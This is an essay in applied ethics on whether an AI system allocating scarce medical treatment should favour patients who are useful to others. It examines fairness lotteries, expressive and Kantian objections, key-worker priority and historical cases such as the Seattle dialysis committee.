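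The children also do not exist yet. If the same children will be born whether or not the researcher lives, any child who dies of the disease could complain that we let the researcher die. But small changes in people's lives affect when they conceive, and therefore who is born. If saving the researcher would lead to different children being born, a child who dies of the disease would not have been better off had we saved her, because that child would never have existed. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, discusses Michael Otsuka's proposal that a theory respects separateness only if it treats these two situations differently. On Otsuka's view, it is easier to justify helping someone who already exists when nobody else has a competing claim. That would greatly weaken the case, suggested by Beckstead's reasoning, for ranking today's patients by their effects on the distant future. Chappell grants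 that there is a moral difference, but thinks it may affect only what we should regret, not whom we should help.

### What consequentialists say in reply

Consequentialists often reply that if the objection means that five deaths are no worse than one, few people will believe it. If it means only that it is sometimes wrong to prevent the worse outcome, it depends on further moral distinctions, such as that between killing and letting die, which most consequentialists reject. Even someone who accepts this particular distinction can't use it to help A, since the doctor lets somebody die whichever patient she treats. In *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, Hirose (2013) considered various interpretations of separateness and argued that none justifies rejecting aggregation.

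Brink's reply is more conciliatory. *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* (Brink, 1993) argued that a utilitarian can respect separateness by adding up benefits while giving priority to worse-off people. *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation* (Brink, 2020) pointed out that a consequentialist can value a just distribution for its own sake, and defended adding up benefits selectively. These arguments defend consequentialism well, but they don't apply to a welfare-maximizing AI, which considers only total welfare.

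Chappell defends maximizing total welfare against this objection. In *Value Receptacles* he imagines Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough antivenom for one of two poison victims and is as indifferent about which to save as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that she is making a serious moral mistake, because she values people only as means to the total. But he argues that a utilitarian can value each person's welfare separately, so that a benefit to one person can outweigh a harm to another without canceling it. Such a utilitarian would feel torn between the two victims and, whichever one she saved, would regret the other's death for that person's own sake.

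This is a convincing answer to the charge that utilitarians must regard people as interchangeable, but it would not change the allocation. A utilitarian who valued everyone separately would still treat the high earner and let the two ordinary patients die, as Connie would. An AI allocator may have no attitudes at all, in which case we can judge only its choices. Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, argues that the usual interpretations of the objection are too easy for consequentialists to answer, because they target parts of the theory that its defenders can amend.

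Chappell has since used the objection against his opponents. He compares Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Jim, who wants only to make the worst-off position less bad. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds anyone who is worse off. Amy's concern for each person doesn't depend on who else is involved, so five deaths trouble her more than one. This is a strong argument against caring only about the worst-off. It has less force against Voorhoeve, who adds up serious claims much as Amy does and ignores only claims that no one could decently press.

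The dispute about very small benefits is harder to settle. Chappell and Meissner use an argument of Derek Parfit's against the principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. Suppose that for each person in a community of just over a million, we must choose between giving that person a year and giving everyone else a minute. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone about two, since a year is about half a million minutes. Following the principle therefore leaves everyone worse off.

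An AI might make the same kind of choice a million times, so the argument matters more for an AI than for a single doctor. But the argument works because each person's small gains eventually make up for the year they gave up. This is compensation within a life, which the critics of utilitarianism accept. The two patients who die so that the high earner can live cannot be compensated this way, because they receive no later gains.

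A maximizer can reply that people would have agreed to the risk beforehand. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone affected would face roughly a two-in-a-million risk of being one of the two ordinary patients. Since each of those patients loses 40 years, the expected loss is about 42 minutes of life, less than the hour that almost everyone gains. If everyone faced the same odds, this would be a reasonable gamble. But people usually know roughly what they earn, so those on ordinary incomes would know in advance that the rule was likely to disadvantage them. Rawls also refused to let the parties to his imagined agreement assume an equal chance of being anyone.

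Limited aggregation also has the technical problem that combining two decisions can reverse both verdicts. Suppose that a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. In one ward, a patient with a claim of strength 10 competes with a patient whose claim has strength 8, and the stronger claim wins. In another, ten patients with claims of 1 compete with one patient whose claim is 5. The claims of 1 are just strong enough to count, so the ten patients win by 10 to 5. Now suppose that a single decision covers both wards, so the hospital must help either both winning sides or both losing sides. The strongest claim against the ten patients is now 8, so their claims no longer count, and the sides that lost separately win together by 13 to 10.

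The philosopher Joe Horton presented reversals of this kind as half of a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. In the other half, a losing group can overtake a winning one even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* rejects the charge. Voorhoeve's simplified cases exclude such mixtures of claims that count and claims that don't. But an AI allocating care for a whole health system would meet them all the time, and who got treated could depend on whether it decided ward by ward or for all the wards at once.

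## The objection from equal moral status

Even if everyone accepted an allocator's way of adding up claims, A could still object to the reason the surgeon got the dose. The surgeon and A have the same disease and need, and the doctor chose the surgeon because she is more useful. Many people think such a choice violates equal moral status, the idea that every person's life and interests matter equally, whatever that person contributes. The maximizer replies that it did count A's life equally, as one unit in the sum. Critics find this reply inadequate but disagree about what it leaves out.

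### Equal needs and equal claims

Some who raise this objection think welfare maximization leaves out fairness, as the philosopher John Broome understands it. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when fairness requires us to choose between people at random, and argued that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. A utilitarian has no reason to toss a coin between two equally good outcomes instead of simply picking one, because the expected total is the same, but tossing the coin seems fairer.

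Broome explains this by distinguishing claims from other reasons. Brock applies the distinction to health care by supposing, as many people do, that medical needs create claims and that equal needs create equal claims. On this view, the surgeon's and A's illnesses give them equally strong claims to the dose. The surgeon's ability to save five lives is a reason to treat her, but it isn't a reason owed to her, so it doesn't strengthen her claim.

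On this theory, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Because fairness concerns only how people fare relative to each other, the perfectly fair course would be to give the dose to nobody, as Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Broome avoids this result by adding a separate requirement that claims should be satisfied. A lottery is a compromise between the two requirements. Somebody gets the dose, which makes the outcome unequal, but A and the surgeon have had the same chance of getting it.

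This also answers Mogensen's objection that someone who loses a coin toss hasn't received any share of the treatment. Piller points out that Broome's argument doesn't need the lost chance to be worth anything to the loser. The toss is fairer than simply choosing the surgeon because it treats the two patients alike in one respect.

Even if preferring the surgeon is unfair to A, the hospital may not have to toss a coin. Brock thinks the preference is unfair, but that a large enough benefit to others can justify it without making it fair. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, took the same view of a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argued that a coin toss is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness.

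His verdict weakens A's case for a coin toss. Tossing a coin between five people and one saves three on average, two fewer than saving the five outright. Tossing a coin between A and the surgeon saves (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 lives on average, two and a half fewer than giving her the dose. If fairness doesn't justify losing two lives in the first case, it is hard to see why it would justify losing more in the second. Broome could answer that his five all have claims to be saved, and that satisfying more claims is better, whereas the surgeon's patients have no claim to the drug. But he relies on the greater good to override fairness, and the patients' lives are part of the greater good whether or not they have claims.

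The fairness objection is stronger when the advantage is small. In the earlier example, a patient's one-in-a-billion chance of a discovery was worth nine hours of life to other people. Tossing a coin between that patient and another would lose four and a half of those hours on average, so giving fairness almost any weight would justify the toss. Broome makes a similar point about need. If two people are equally hungry, it is fair to give each an even chance of getting the food, and Broome finds it implausible that someone should lose that chance entirely for being very slightly less hungry.

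Brock also considers giving A a smaller chance, in proportion to the number of people on each side. With five patients depending on the surgeon, A would have one chance in seven. The expected number of survivors would be

1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 6 ≈ 5.3,

which reduces the cost of fairness to about 0.7 of a life. But this lottery is fair only if the surgeon's patients have claims of their own. Brock says that they do, since everyone whose life is at stake has an equal claim to be saved. If A's claim is a claim to this drug, however, the five have no competing claim, because they don't need the drug. Piller notes that Broome's theory doesn't settle what people's claims are claims to. The answer matters a great deal here, because if patients have a claim on the health service to save their lives, fairness itself gives the surgeon's side the better odds.

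Proportional lotteries can also produce alarming results when needs differ. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagined one person who needs a medicine to save her life and another who needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, the lottery would seem to give the second person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. A system that made a million such choices would let about a thousand people die to save fingers. According to Piller, Broome's theory doesn't require this, because letting such a weak claim win would be more unfair than overriding it.

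The formula for V(i) has no term for any of this. A designer could add one, but would have to decide how many lives a fair chance is worth. Piller says that on Broome's view no algorithm can replace judging each case on its merits. Brock found no principled answer to the related question of how much weight to give indirect benefits.

### Patients C, D and E

Du Toit and Millum deny that counting indirect benefits is unfair in itself. They grant that putting employed patients ahead of unemployed ones may compound an existing injustice. But in the surgeon case, A might be a millionaire on vacation who is already better off than the surgeon. Ignoring indirect benefits can compound injustice too. Manual laborers and office workers may gain equally from rehabilitation after a road accident, but the laborers will miss more work without it. The effect on their families is a reason to treat the poorer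 group first.

Their main example involves two patients, C and D, who need the same lifesaving treatment. D has a sick child, E, whom nobody else can look after, so if D dies, E will die too. All three have the same interest in staying alive. An allocator who considers only C and D gives E's interest no weight, which seems inconsistent with respecting everyone's equal status.

C may still feel unfairly treated. To find out why, du Toit and Millum change the case so that E has the same disease as D, and each of them needs only half a dose while C needs all of it. The drug would now save both D and E directly. Du Toit and Millum think C has the same complaint as before, if C has any. The complaint must then be about losing to a larger number of people, which is a general problem about aggregation and is unrelated to D's usefulness.

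Brock can agree that the two cases are alike, because he thinks C should have a fair chance in both. Frances Kamm would treat them differently. She thinks it is fair to prefer the fast runner who can carry some of the drug to another patient, but unfair to prefer a doctor who would save that patient by other means, since only the runner helps the drug do what it was designed to do. Du Toit and Millum test this idea with a parent who has cystic fibrosis and a child who depends on that parent to survive until treatment. On Kamm's view, whether the child's life counts could depend on whether the child has cystic fibrosis or some other fatal disease, and it is difficult to believe that this matters.

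The example of E shows that a blanket rule against indirect benefits can fail to treat people equally. It gives much less support for prioritizing the high earner, whose taxes would help a million people by an hour each. Du Toit and Millum say that tiny or economic benefits might not count, provided they aren't excluded for being indirect. It may also matter that D is a parent, since needing your mother is different from needing a productive taxpayer. Few people would take D's priority to mean that D is a better or more valuable person than C.

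### Passed over for not being useful

Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. The surgeon has little reason to complain under this principle, even though the hospital saves her for the sake of her patients, because she needs the drug as much as A does, benefits from getting it, and presumably wants to come first. Kamm suggested that the patient with a complaint is the one who loses. The hospital turns A away because it finds that A could not be of use. In Brock's version, A goes without treatment, or without a fair chance of it, solely because A is not a means to other people's benefit.

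Du Toit and Millum reply by comparing the hospital to a sweatshop owner who gives his workers a break in the middle of their shift only because he discovers that they make more clothes that way. He treats them merely as means even though he benefits them, because their benefit plays no part in his decision. By contrast, a hospital that counts both direct and indirect benefits gives A's survival the same weight as the surgeon's, and it would give A the dose if A were the only patient.

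Mogensen thinks the Kantian charge is confused. He uses other philosophers to test his ideas, for example, and sees nothing wrong with that. He thinks it is wrong to treat someone almost like an object with no sense or reason, but that a hospital can rank patients by usefulness without doing so.

A further difficulty is that the hospital may not be using A at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child in danger of falling from a balcony. The usher pushes her for a purpose but doesn't seem to use her, because her presence contributes nothing to the rescue. On one account, an agent uses a person only if the agent intends that person's presence or participation to help achieve the goal. A's presence doesn't help the surgeon's patients, so on this account the hospital isn't treating A as a means,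 let alone merely as one.

These replies work for the maximizer, but they would fail for some similar systems. Suppose a company's clinic dropped b(i), the direct benefit, from the formula and ranked sick employees only by E[ΔW₋ᵢ], the expected effect on everyone else. The clinic would then be in the sweatshop owner's position, because it would ignore whether a cure was good for the patient when choosing whom to cure.

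A Kantian could also restate the complaint as a failure to treat A as an end, since Kant thought we can wrong people without using them, for example by showing contempt for them. But losing out does not by itself show that the hospital failed to treat A as an end. *How to Treat Persons*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Samuel Kerstein, argues that hospitals can prefer younger patients to older ones and still respect them equally, because dying may frustrate a young person's agency more. That defense depends on what the patients themselves stand to lose, though, and A stands to lose as much as the surgeon does. To decide whether preferring the surgeon shows contempt for A, we need to know what makes a choice contemptuous when nobody involved feels contempt.

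### How a policy can insult people

Mogensen looks for a theory of equality that explains why ranking patients by usefulness in a public health service seems somehow inegalitarian. Concern about the distribution of welfare doesn't explain it, because favoring the more useful patient can help people who are even worse off, as the case of Arkady and Baruq showed.

Luck egalitarians object only to inequalities that result from luck rather than choice. But if all the inequalities in the case are due to luck, helping Arkady may still be the best way to reduce them overall. Mogensen's earlier point would apply to a stricter rule that never allowed lucky attributes to affect who gets treated, because a coin toss also makes treatment depend on luck.

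The political philosopher Michael Walzer held that each good should be distributed on its own proper basis, and that for medicine this basis is need. Mogensen raises two problems with this view. First, when patients' needs are equal, any way of choosing between them has to rely on something other than need, and we accept lotteries, which do. Second, a hospital could count only usefulness that improves health, such as a surgeon's, and then it wouldn't be making medicine serve an outside purpose.

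Relational egalitarians, who think equality is mainly about how citizens treat one another, can still object that the policy makes less useful patients second-class citizens. Mogensen thinks this objection has some truth but needs a deeper explanation. Suppose two people run a market stall together and one of them pockets all the profits. He isn't treating his partner as an equal, but this is unjust because he took more than his share. If ranking patients similarly fails to treat them as equals, there should be a more basic explanation of what is wrong with it, and none of the other theories provides one.

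If I tell you to your face that you are beneath me, I fail to treat you as an equal, and that is enough to explain why the remark is wrong. Mogensen argues that ranking patients by usefulness is wrong in a similar way, because of what it expresses about them.

A policy can express something that nobody intended. In Mogensen's example, a cartoonist draws a monster to represent a finance minister who has cut services for vulnerable people. By accident, the drawing closely resembles Goya's painting of Saturn devouring his son, so viewers will understand it as showing a government that eats its own young. The cartoon takes its meaning from the painting, rather than the reverse, because the painting is famous.

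Mogensen thinks social practices acquire meanings in the same way. He cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that racial profiling of Black Americans would be objectionable even if the police had accurate statistics and no prejudice. It would still resemble familiar practices that grew out of racial hostility, and would still suggest that Black people are criminal by nature.

In countries like Britain, a health service that gave priority to useful patients would appear to treat some citizens as deserving less of something that marks them as equal members of society. This is because people there regard health care as something the community owes to each of its members. Aneurin Bevan, the minister who founded the National Health Service, refused to charge better-off patients because he feared that this would create one standard of care for them and another for everyone else. Many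 people there also believe in meritocracy, the view that talented and productive people deserve more. Priority for useful patients would often favor those same people, so it would look like a reward for merit, even if the officials responsible were utilitarians who didn't believe that anyone deserved anything.

Mogensen finds some support in an Australian survey, in which far fewer people strongly opposed giving priority to parents of young children than opposed giving it to people who contribute more to society. Parenthood is not usually a sign of merit, so his theory predicts this difference. But the view that only urgent interests should count also predicts it, because small children badly need their parents.

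The argument depends on which resemblance people notice, and there may be several. Airlines tell adults to put on their own oxygen masks before helping children because the adults can then help others, and parents don't take offense. If the public thought of surgeons in an epidemic this way, treating them first might not seem like a reward for merit. It would be much harder to get the public to see priority for high earners this way.

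### Where the insult stops

Mogensen calls objections of this kind both powerful and flimsy. They are powerful because people care intensely about status, which affects their self-respect, happiness and even health. But he doesn't say whether the insult outweighs the lives a policy could save.

Objections based only on what a practice expresses are flimsy, because its meaning can change. If ranking patients would otherwise do a lot of good, the obvious response is to try to remove the insult. People could stop regarding health care as something the state owes every citizen, but Mogensen rejects this because he considers that idea one of the great achievements of social democracy. The other way is to weaken the belief in meritocracy. He favors this anyway, because he thinks the belief turns social life into a competition. He doesn't say that we must do so, because other goals may deserve our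 effort more.

Such objections also depend on the social setting. Suppose a private donor funds deworming in India instead of sub-Saharan Africa because India's faster economic growth will make the recovered workers' productivity more valuable. Mogensen thinks this is probably unobjectionable, because the donor and the two groups of patients belong to different societies and have no shared understanding by which the choice would imply anything about anyone's standing. He compares any remaining unease to that of Western travelers who see swastikas on Buddhist temples in Korea, where the symbol doesn't mean what it means to them. If the Kantian objection were correct, the donor would be as much at fault as a government making the same kind of choice.

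The example is convenient for him because the two groups live on different continents. A foreign charity that runs one clinic in one town would have to choose between neighbors. If it treated the engineer before the street sweeper because engineers are more useful, the street sweeper would know what that meant locally, even if the donor didn't. A giver who doesn't share the recipients' culture can still insult them if the people being compared share a culture with each other.

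### One system in many countries

Mogensen was writing about governments and donors, but his argument applies readily to AI. If a practice can insult people whatever its designers intended, it doesn't matter that an AI has no contempt for anyone, or perhaps no attitudes at all. A British hospital that let software rank patients by V(i) would convey the same message as one whose managers ranked them by hand, and might convey it more strongly. A doctor can explain to A that five people are waiting for operations that only the surgeon can perform, but a list that gives the surgeon a 6 and A a 1 looks like a grade and doesn't mention those five people.

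The same list could mean something else in another country. The resemblance that troubles Mogensen might be missing where people think of health care as an ordinary purchase, or where belief in meritocracy is weak. Whether a global system's rankings would express a verdict on people's standing would therefore depend on who was using the system, what they were giving out and what local people took the ranking to resemble.

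A developer might respond by turning the ranking off in countries with strong public health services and leaving it on elsewhere. The ranking would then apply mostly to people whose governments had never promised them equal care, which seems backwards. Anyone who finds this unjust must think that something besides the insult is wrong with the ranking. The obvious candidate is unfairness, because equally sick patients have the same need for care whichever country they live in. But if patients' claims to care are claims against their own governments, those claims may differ from country to country.

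A system used in many countries could also change the setting Mogensen's argument depends on. Patients in Leeds and Lagos might know that the same software had scored them both. Mogensen allows that an interpretation can give a practice a demeaning meaning for the first time, by making people notice a resemblance they had missed. If newspapers in one country described the scores as measures of human worth, people elsewhere could easily come to see them that way too. Cultural differences would then protect the system less than they protect a private donor.

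### Keeping the ranking secret

If the objection is to the message a ranking sends, a hospital might try keeping the ranking secret. Mogensen leans toward the view that this sort of wrong requires both a demeaning message and someone who takes offense. On that view, a ranking that nobody ever discovered would not be wrong in this way, because it would offend no one. Alternatively, a demeaning message could be wrong even if nobody feels hurt. But if the meaning of a practice depends on what its audience notices, a secret ranking may not have much of a message.

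This seems to me a weakness in the account rather than a point in favor of secrecy. Suppose hospital staff mock an unconscious patient who never finds out. Most people would say the staff wronged him, however well they kept the secret.

Keeping the rule secret also doesn't make it less unfair. A had as strong a claim to the dose as the surgeon but no chance of getting it, whether or not A knew why. Secrecy also creates a new problem for relational egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that equals must be ready to justify their actions to each other on principles both can accept. A hospital that hides its rule from patients can't justify the rule to them.

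People who have relied on a different rule would also have a complaint. Du Toit and Millum consider organ donors who expect a transplant service to look only at the benefit to the recipient. If the service also counted benefits to others, it would be giving away the donors' organs on terms they might not have agreed to. Du Toit and Millum recommend telling the public about the change and making sure donors know about it before they consent.

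Such a policy would also be hard to keep secret. One doctor who favored a patient for being a surgeon might go unnoticed, but a system that made thousands of decisions would leave a pattern in who lived and who died. Concealment would probably delay the insult and make it worse, because people who discovered the policy would also have evidence that officials had expected them to object.

Publishing everyone's score would not solve the problem, because it would send every patient the demeaning message. A hospital that wants to give the surgeon priority would do better to use a reason it could give A openly, such as that the surgeon is needed in the operating room this week. That reason concerns a particular job, and the hospital can give it without ranking the two of them as people.

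## Priority for key workers only, and the record of medical triage

Many ethicists and pandemic planners take a middle position. They let a person's usefulness count when it serves the purpose of the scarce resource or the emergency at hand, but never as a measure of the person's value to society. The usual form of this position is key-worker priority, which favors people only because they perform a specific task that the emergency requires. For example, a hospital might give a surgeon priority for treatment because its operating room needs her this week. A social worth criterion would rank people by their general value to society, so the hospital would have to compare the surgeon with a judge, a novelist and a mother of six.

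The middle position, giving priority only to key workers, appeals to people who want to save the surgeon without also putting the high earner ahead of everyone else. But its best-known philosophical version would not put the surgeon first.

### The runner and the doctor

In Kamm's runner case, three patients, A, B and C, need the same drug. She thinks it fair to choose B over A because B can carry a share of it to C. Brock quotes her view that a personal characteristic may count "if it helps better distribute what we have".

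If B is instead a doctor who would cure C of some other illness, Kamm thinks preferring B is unfair to A. On her view, we should aim for "the best outcome for which our resource was specifically designed", rather than the most good we could do with it. The drug in this case wasn't designed to keep doctors working.

Kamm, in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, later imagined a doctor and a janitor who need the same medicine, where only the doctor would go on to save someone else. She wrote that the better outcome "need not be sufficient reason to deny equal chances" to the two of them. Her example involves only one extra life, and her wording leaves open whether saving five, as the surgeon would, could be sufficient reason.

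Brock, like du Toit and Millum, counts C as a direct beneficiary in the runner case. If A were alone on one island and B and C, a small child, were together on another, we might send the drug to B with instructions to give part of it to C. C's survival would be one of our reasons for sending it. If Brock is right, the runner case shows only that we may consider everyone who needs the drug and whom the drug can reach, which few people would deny. It leaves open what to do about people who need something else.

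### A standard for each good

Walzer offers a broader reason to limit the role of usefulness in setting priorities. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that each good should be distributed by its own standard, which he derived from the good's social meaning. According to Ronald Dworkin's review in The New York Review of Books, these standards included need for medicine, desert for honors and punishment, talent for higher education, and the employer's needs for jobs. Injustice arises when people who hold one good use it to take over another, as when the rich buy public offices. A hospital that favored successful people would similarly let success at work give them an advantage in getting medical care.

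Brock holds that an institution's purpose rests on a shared understanding, so one participant can't change it at will. A judge who uses trials to punish his enemies, for example, doesn't make revenge the purpose of the criminal courts. But Brock sees no conceptual mistake in a whole society deciding that its health system should serve both health and the economy. Anyone who wants health care to serve health alone therefore needs a moral argument and can't rely on the definition of health care.

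Dworkin objected that people don't share the meanings Walzer relied on. Walzer replied that some interpretations of a tradition are better than others, and compared the task to a judge's search for the principles underlying the law. Dworkin answered, in The New York Review of Books, that America's record on medicine fits at least three interpretations. Americans may leave medicine to the market, with some inconsistent exceptions for the poor. They may distribute it by need, with inconsistent concessions to the rich. Or the market with exactly those exceptions may itself be the principle. Dworkin thought that choosing between them requires a view of justice that doesn't come from the practice. A hospital whose staff and patients disagree about priority for nurses would have the same problem if it tried to settle the question by appealing to the meaning of health care.

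In *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, Persad and du Toit (2019) add that Walzer's theory shows at most that health is different from other goods, not that it matters more. Walzer wanted the public to pay for everyone's care so that illness would not deprive people of other opportunities. Where no such system exists, his aim gives health officials little reason to ignore the opportunities people lose through illness.

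Keeping the spheres apart can also be wasteful. In Persad and du Toit's example, a health ministry introduces a foreign insect-eating species to reduce malaria, ignoring the damage it will do to ecosystems. The environment ministry then pays to exterminate the species, ignoring the effect on malaria. Money also moves easily between spheres. Brock supposes that research on one of two equally serious diseases would also benefit farming. A medical research agency might refuse to consider this benefit, but the agriculture department could add funds for that research, and patients with that disease would still have an advantage.

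Kamm's limit and Walzer's fall in different places, and planners who appeal to the emergency draw a third line:

| Candidate | Serves the drug's own purpose | Serves health | Serves the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner who carries the drug to another patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeon who will treat other illnesses | No | Yes | Only if the emergency requires her operations |
| Engineer who keeps a hospital's power on | No | Arguably | Yes |
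| High earner who pays more tax | No | No | No |

People who agree that usefulness should count only for the purpose at hand may therefore disagree about whether to put the surgeon first. The engineer's case depends instead on whether they count keeping the lights on in a hospital as health care.

### What a drug is for

If Griffin is right that we should consider medical resources in general, including doctors, then saving the surgeon serves the purpose of those resources, and Kamm's reason against preferring her no longer applies.

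Du Toit and Millum call the middle position the function argument and illustrate it with an influenza vaccine. The argument allows a clinic to vaccinate someone who makes the vaccine before someone who works in a laundry, because the vaccine maker's work will prevent influenza. It doesn't allow the clinic to vaccinate employed people before unemployed people for the sake of the economy. Many people would accept both results. But the function argument has the same problem as Brock's definition of a direct benefit. The purpose of cetuximab, a drug for some cancers of the head, neck and bowel, could be to treat those cancers, to prolong life or to save lives.

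A thing's function may not depend on how people describe it. According to the philosopher Larry Wright, a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it exists. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. Du Toit and Millum grant that this definition works fairly well for a transplanted kidney, whose function is to clear waste from the blood. It works badly for drugs, since a company may have developed cetuximab to shrink tumors, extend lives or make a profit. If the reason was profit, a hospital that sold its supply to the highest bidder would be respecting the drug's function, which is the sort of takeover Walzer wanted to prevent.

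A drug's original purpose may also be irrelevant. Persad and du Toit mention thalidomide, which its makers sold as a sedative and which caused birth defects. Doctors later found that it could treat cancer, and nobody thinks they should have hesitated to use it for that. A defender of purposes might say that the drug's real purpose was always to promote health. But this implausibly implies that there would be something wrong with selling an antique bottle of thalidomide to raise money for a school.

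Even if everyone agreed on the purpose, that purpose might not matter morally. Du Toit and Millum's example of the parent with cystic fibrosis counts against both the function argument and Kamm's view, because on both, the child's life counts only if the child also has the disease.

Claims to the drug may be a better basis for Kamm's intuition than the drug's purpose. In the runner case, C needs the drug and so may have a claim to it, while the doctor's patient doesn't need it and has no such claim. This version doesn't depend on how anyone describes the drug. But it would deny priority to nearly all key workers, because a vaccinated nurse's patients need her care rather than her dose. It also depends on what patients have a claim to, which is unsettled.

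Giving priority only to key workers therefore fails as a principle about what resources are for, but it is more defensible as a practical rule. A planner can name the task in advance, check who performs it, and end the priority when the emergency ends. The rule is justified only if the task is short of workers and treatment can get them back to it in time.

### Penicillin at the front

Penicillin was still scarce in 1943, and American army doctors in North Africa had two groups of soldiers who could benefit from it. Some had infected battle wounds, and others had gonorrhea that older drugs had failed to cure. As bioethicists usually tell the story, the army treated the men with gonorrhea first because they could return to the front within days. The wounded men were sicker, and most people would say they deserved the drug more.

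This is an unusually pure case of key-worker priority. The task was specific, the men could return to it quickly, and they were not chosen as a reward. The case also shows that a drug's purpose may do little to settle who should get it. Penicillin kills bacteria in either group, and the army's purpose decided which group received it. Someone who thought the war unjust would have had no reason to accept the priority, however well it worked.

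### The Seattle committee

In 1960, Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, devised a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, letting a machine clean their blood week after week. Permanent kidney failure no longer had to be fatal. But treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and the first outpatient center, which opened at Seattle's Swedish Hospital in 1962, had three beds. Northwest Kidney Centers' *Dr. Christopher Blagg writes about the start of dialysis in Seattle* puts its capacity at nine patients, while University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* puts it at up to 12.

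According to Scribner (2002), a committee of physicians first decided which patients were medically and psychiatrically suitable, and a committee of seven anonymous citizens then chose among them. According to Healio's *Seattle nephrologist and dialysis pioneer Christopher R. Blagg, MD, FRCP, dies* (2022), 30 people applied in the first 13 months, and the physicians found 17 suitable. The center accepted ten of them, and the other seven died. Du Toit and Millum give 17 as the number of places, apparently because someone confused it with the number of suitable patients.

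Alexander (1962) made the committee famous with an article in *Life* magazine. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. The center's doctors told them there were no guidelines. The committee ruled out children and anyone over 45 on the doctors' advice. It then ruled out everyone who lived outside Washington State, because the state's taxpayers had helped pay for the research. For the remaining candidates, it drew up a list of factors including sex, marital status, dependents, income, net worth, education, occupation, emotional stability, past performance and future potential.

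Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The members had five candidates for two places: a housewife with two children, a chemist, an accountant, a small businessman with three children and an aircraft worker with six. The housewife lived too far away, and her husband couldn't afford to move the family. One member favored the chemist and the accountant, whose education suggested the "highest potential of service to society". The surgeon was impressed that the businessman was active in his church. The labor leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. They chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

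The labor leader was estimating how replaceable the patient was, with a future stepfather taking his place. The surgeon asked how anyone could be sure of that. Other remarks mixed several reasons. Churchgoing might show that a patient would keep to the strict diet and so get more direct benefit from treatment, that he would help other people, or that he deserved to live. The members also disagreed about what counted. The lawyer thought that in theory a man's contribution to society should determine the choice, but doubted that a great symphony would outweigh the needs of a woman with six children. The labor leader said that a man's job, education and wealth meant nothing to him.

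Alexander asked whether the committee should save the man who could contribute most or the man whose death would leave the greatest burden. A maximizer would add the two together, since both are effects on other people, but the committee had no common scale for doing so. She wrote that, judging by the committee's record so far, a candidate would be well advised to father a great many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

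Du Toit and Millum report that some critics thought ranking people by their value to society was an affront to equality. Others accepted the idea in principle but expected it to do more harm than good. University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* also records a charge of middle-class bias. Futility Closet's *The Seattle God Committee* (2011) quotes a description of the preferred candidate as someone who "had demonstrated achievement through hard work". Alexander, who admired the committee members, had already observed that they were much like the patients.

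The committee was comparing candidates' whole lives, not giving priority to key workers. No emergency required an aircraft worker, and none of the candidates had a job that the other patients' survival depended on. The committee's trouble comparing lives is therefore better evidence against a social worth criterion than against priority for a nurse in an epidemic.

### The turn to medical criteria

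At their first meeting, the Seattle committee members seriously discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon was almost ready to vote for it. The committee stopped choosing patients because home dialysis freed enough beds at the center to meet the need, and it dissolved in 1967. By one estimate in University of Washington Magazine, it had accepted 60 of about 80 suitable patients since 1962. According to Governing, panels in other cities kept choosing until Medicare, the federal health insurance program, took on the cost under a 1972 law.

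Transplant organs are still scarce. According to Du Toit and Millum, the United Network for Organ Sharing, which has long managed organ allocation in the United States, considers urgency, prognosis, waiting time and distance from the organ when choosing among compatible patients. Britain, Australia and New Zealand have similar policies, and none of these countries appears to consider benefits to third parties. American kidney rules give extra priority to people who once donated an organ, but this repays a past gift and doesn't depend on a forecast of what they will do.

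The American organ network says that "certain social aspects of utility should not be taken into account", because social worth is a matter of opinion and because it is a matter of luck. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds*, a qualitative study of attitudes to organ allocation, finds neither reason convincing. Some accounts of social worth might be as defensible as medical criteria, and a good prognosis is often luck too. A better reason for the exclusion is that a transplant list is not a response to a particular emergency. Almost everyone on it is useful to somebody, so an allocator who counted usefulness would soon have to compare very different kinds of contribution.

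Social judgments can also remain in a medical measure. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures the burden of disease. Its developers meant it to take no account of anything about patients except age and sex. But as Brock points out, early versions gave more weight to years in middle life, mainly because children and old people depend on people of that age. The age weights thus included indirect benefits to some extent.

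They can also enter before the ranking starts, because a committee at each transplant center decides who goes on the waiting list. *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees*, a 2025 plan for a review of the research, cites studies that found bias in the listing of Black patients for liver transplants, including disparities in how reviewers rated their psychological and social circumstances. Practices also vary between centers. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint calls for greater transparency in organ transplant selection committees* reports that three doctors compare today's committees to the "God Committees" of the 1960s and want patients to take part in the decisions.

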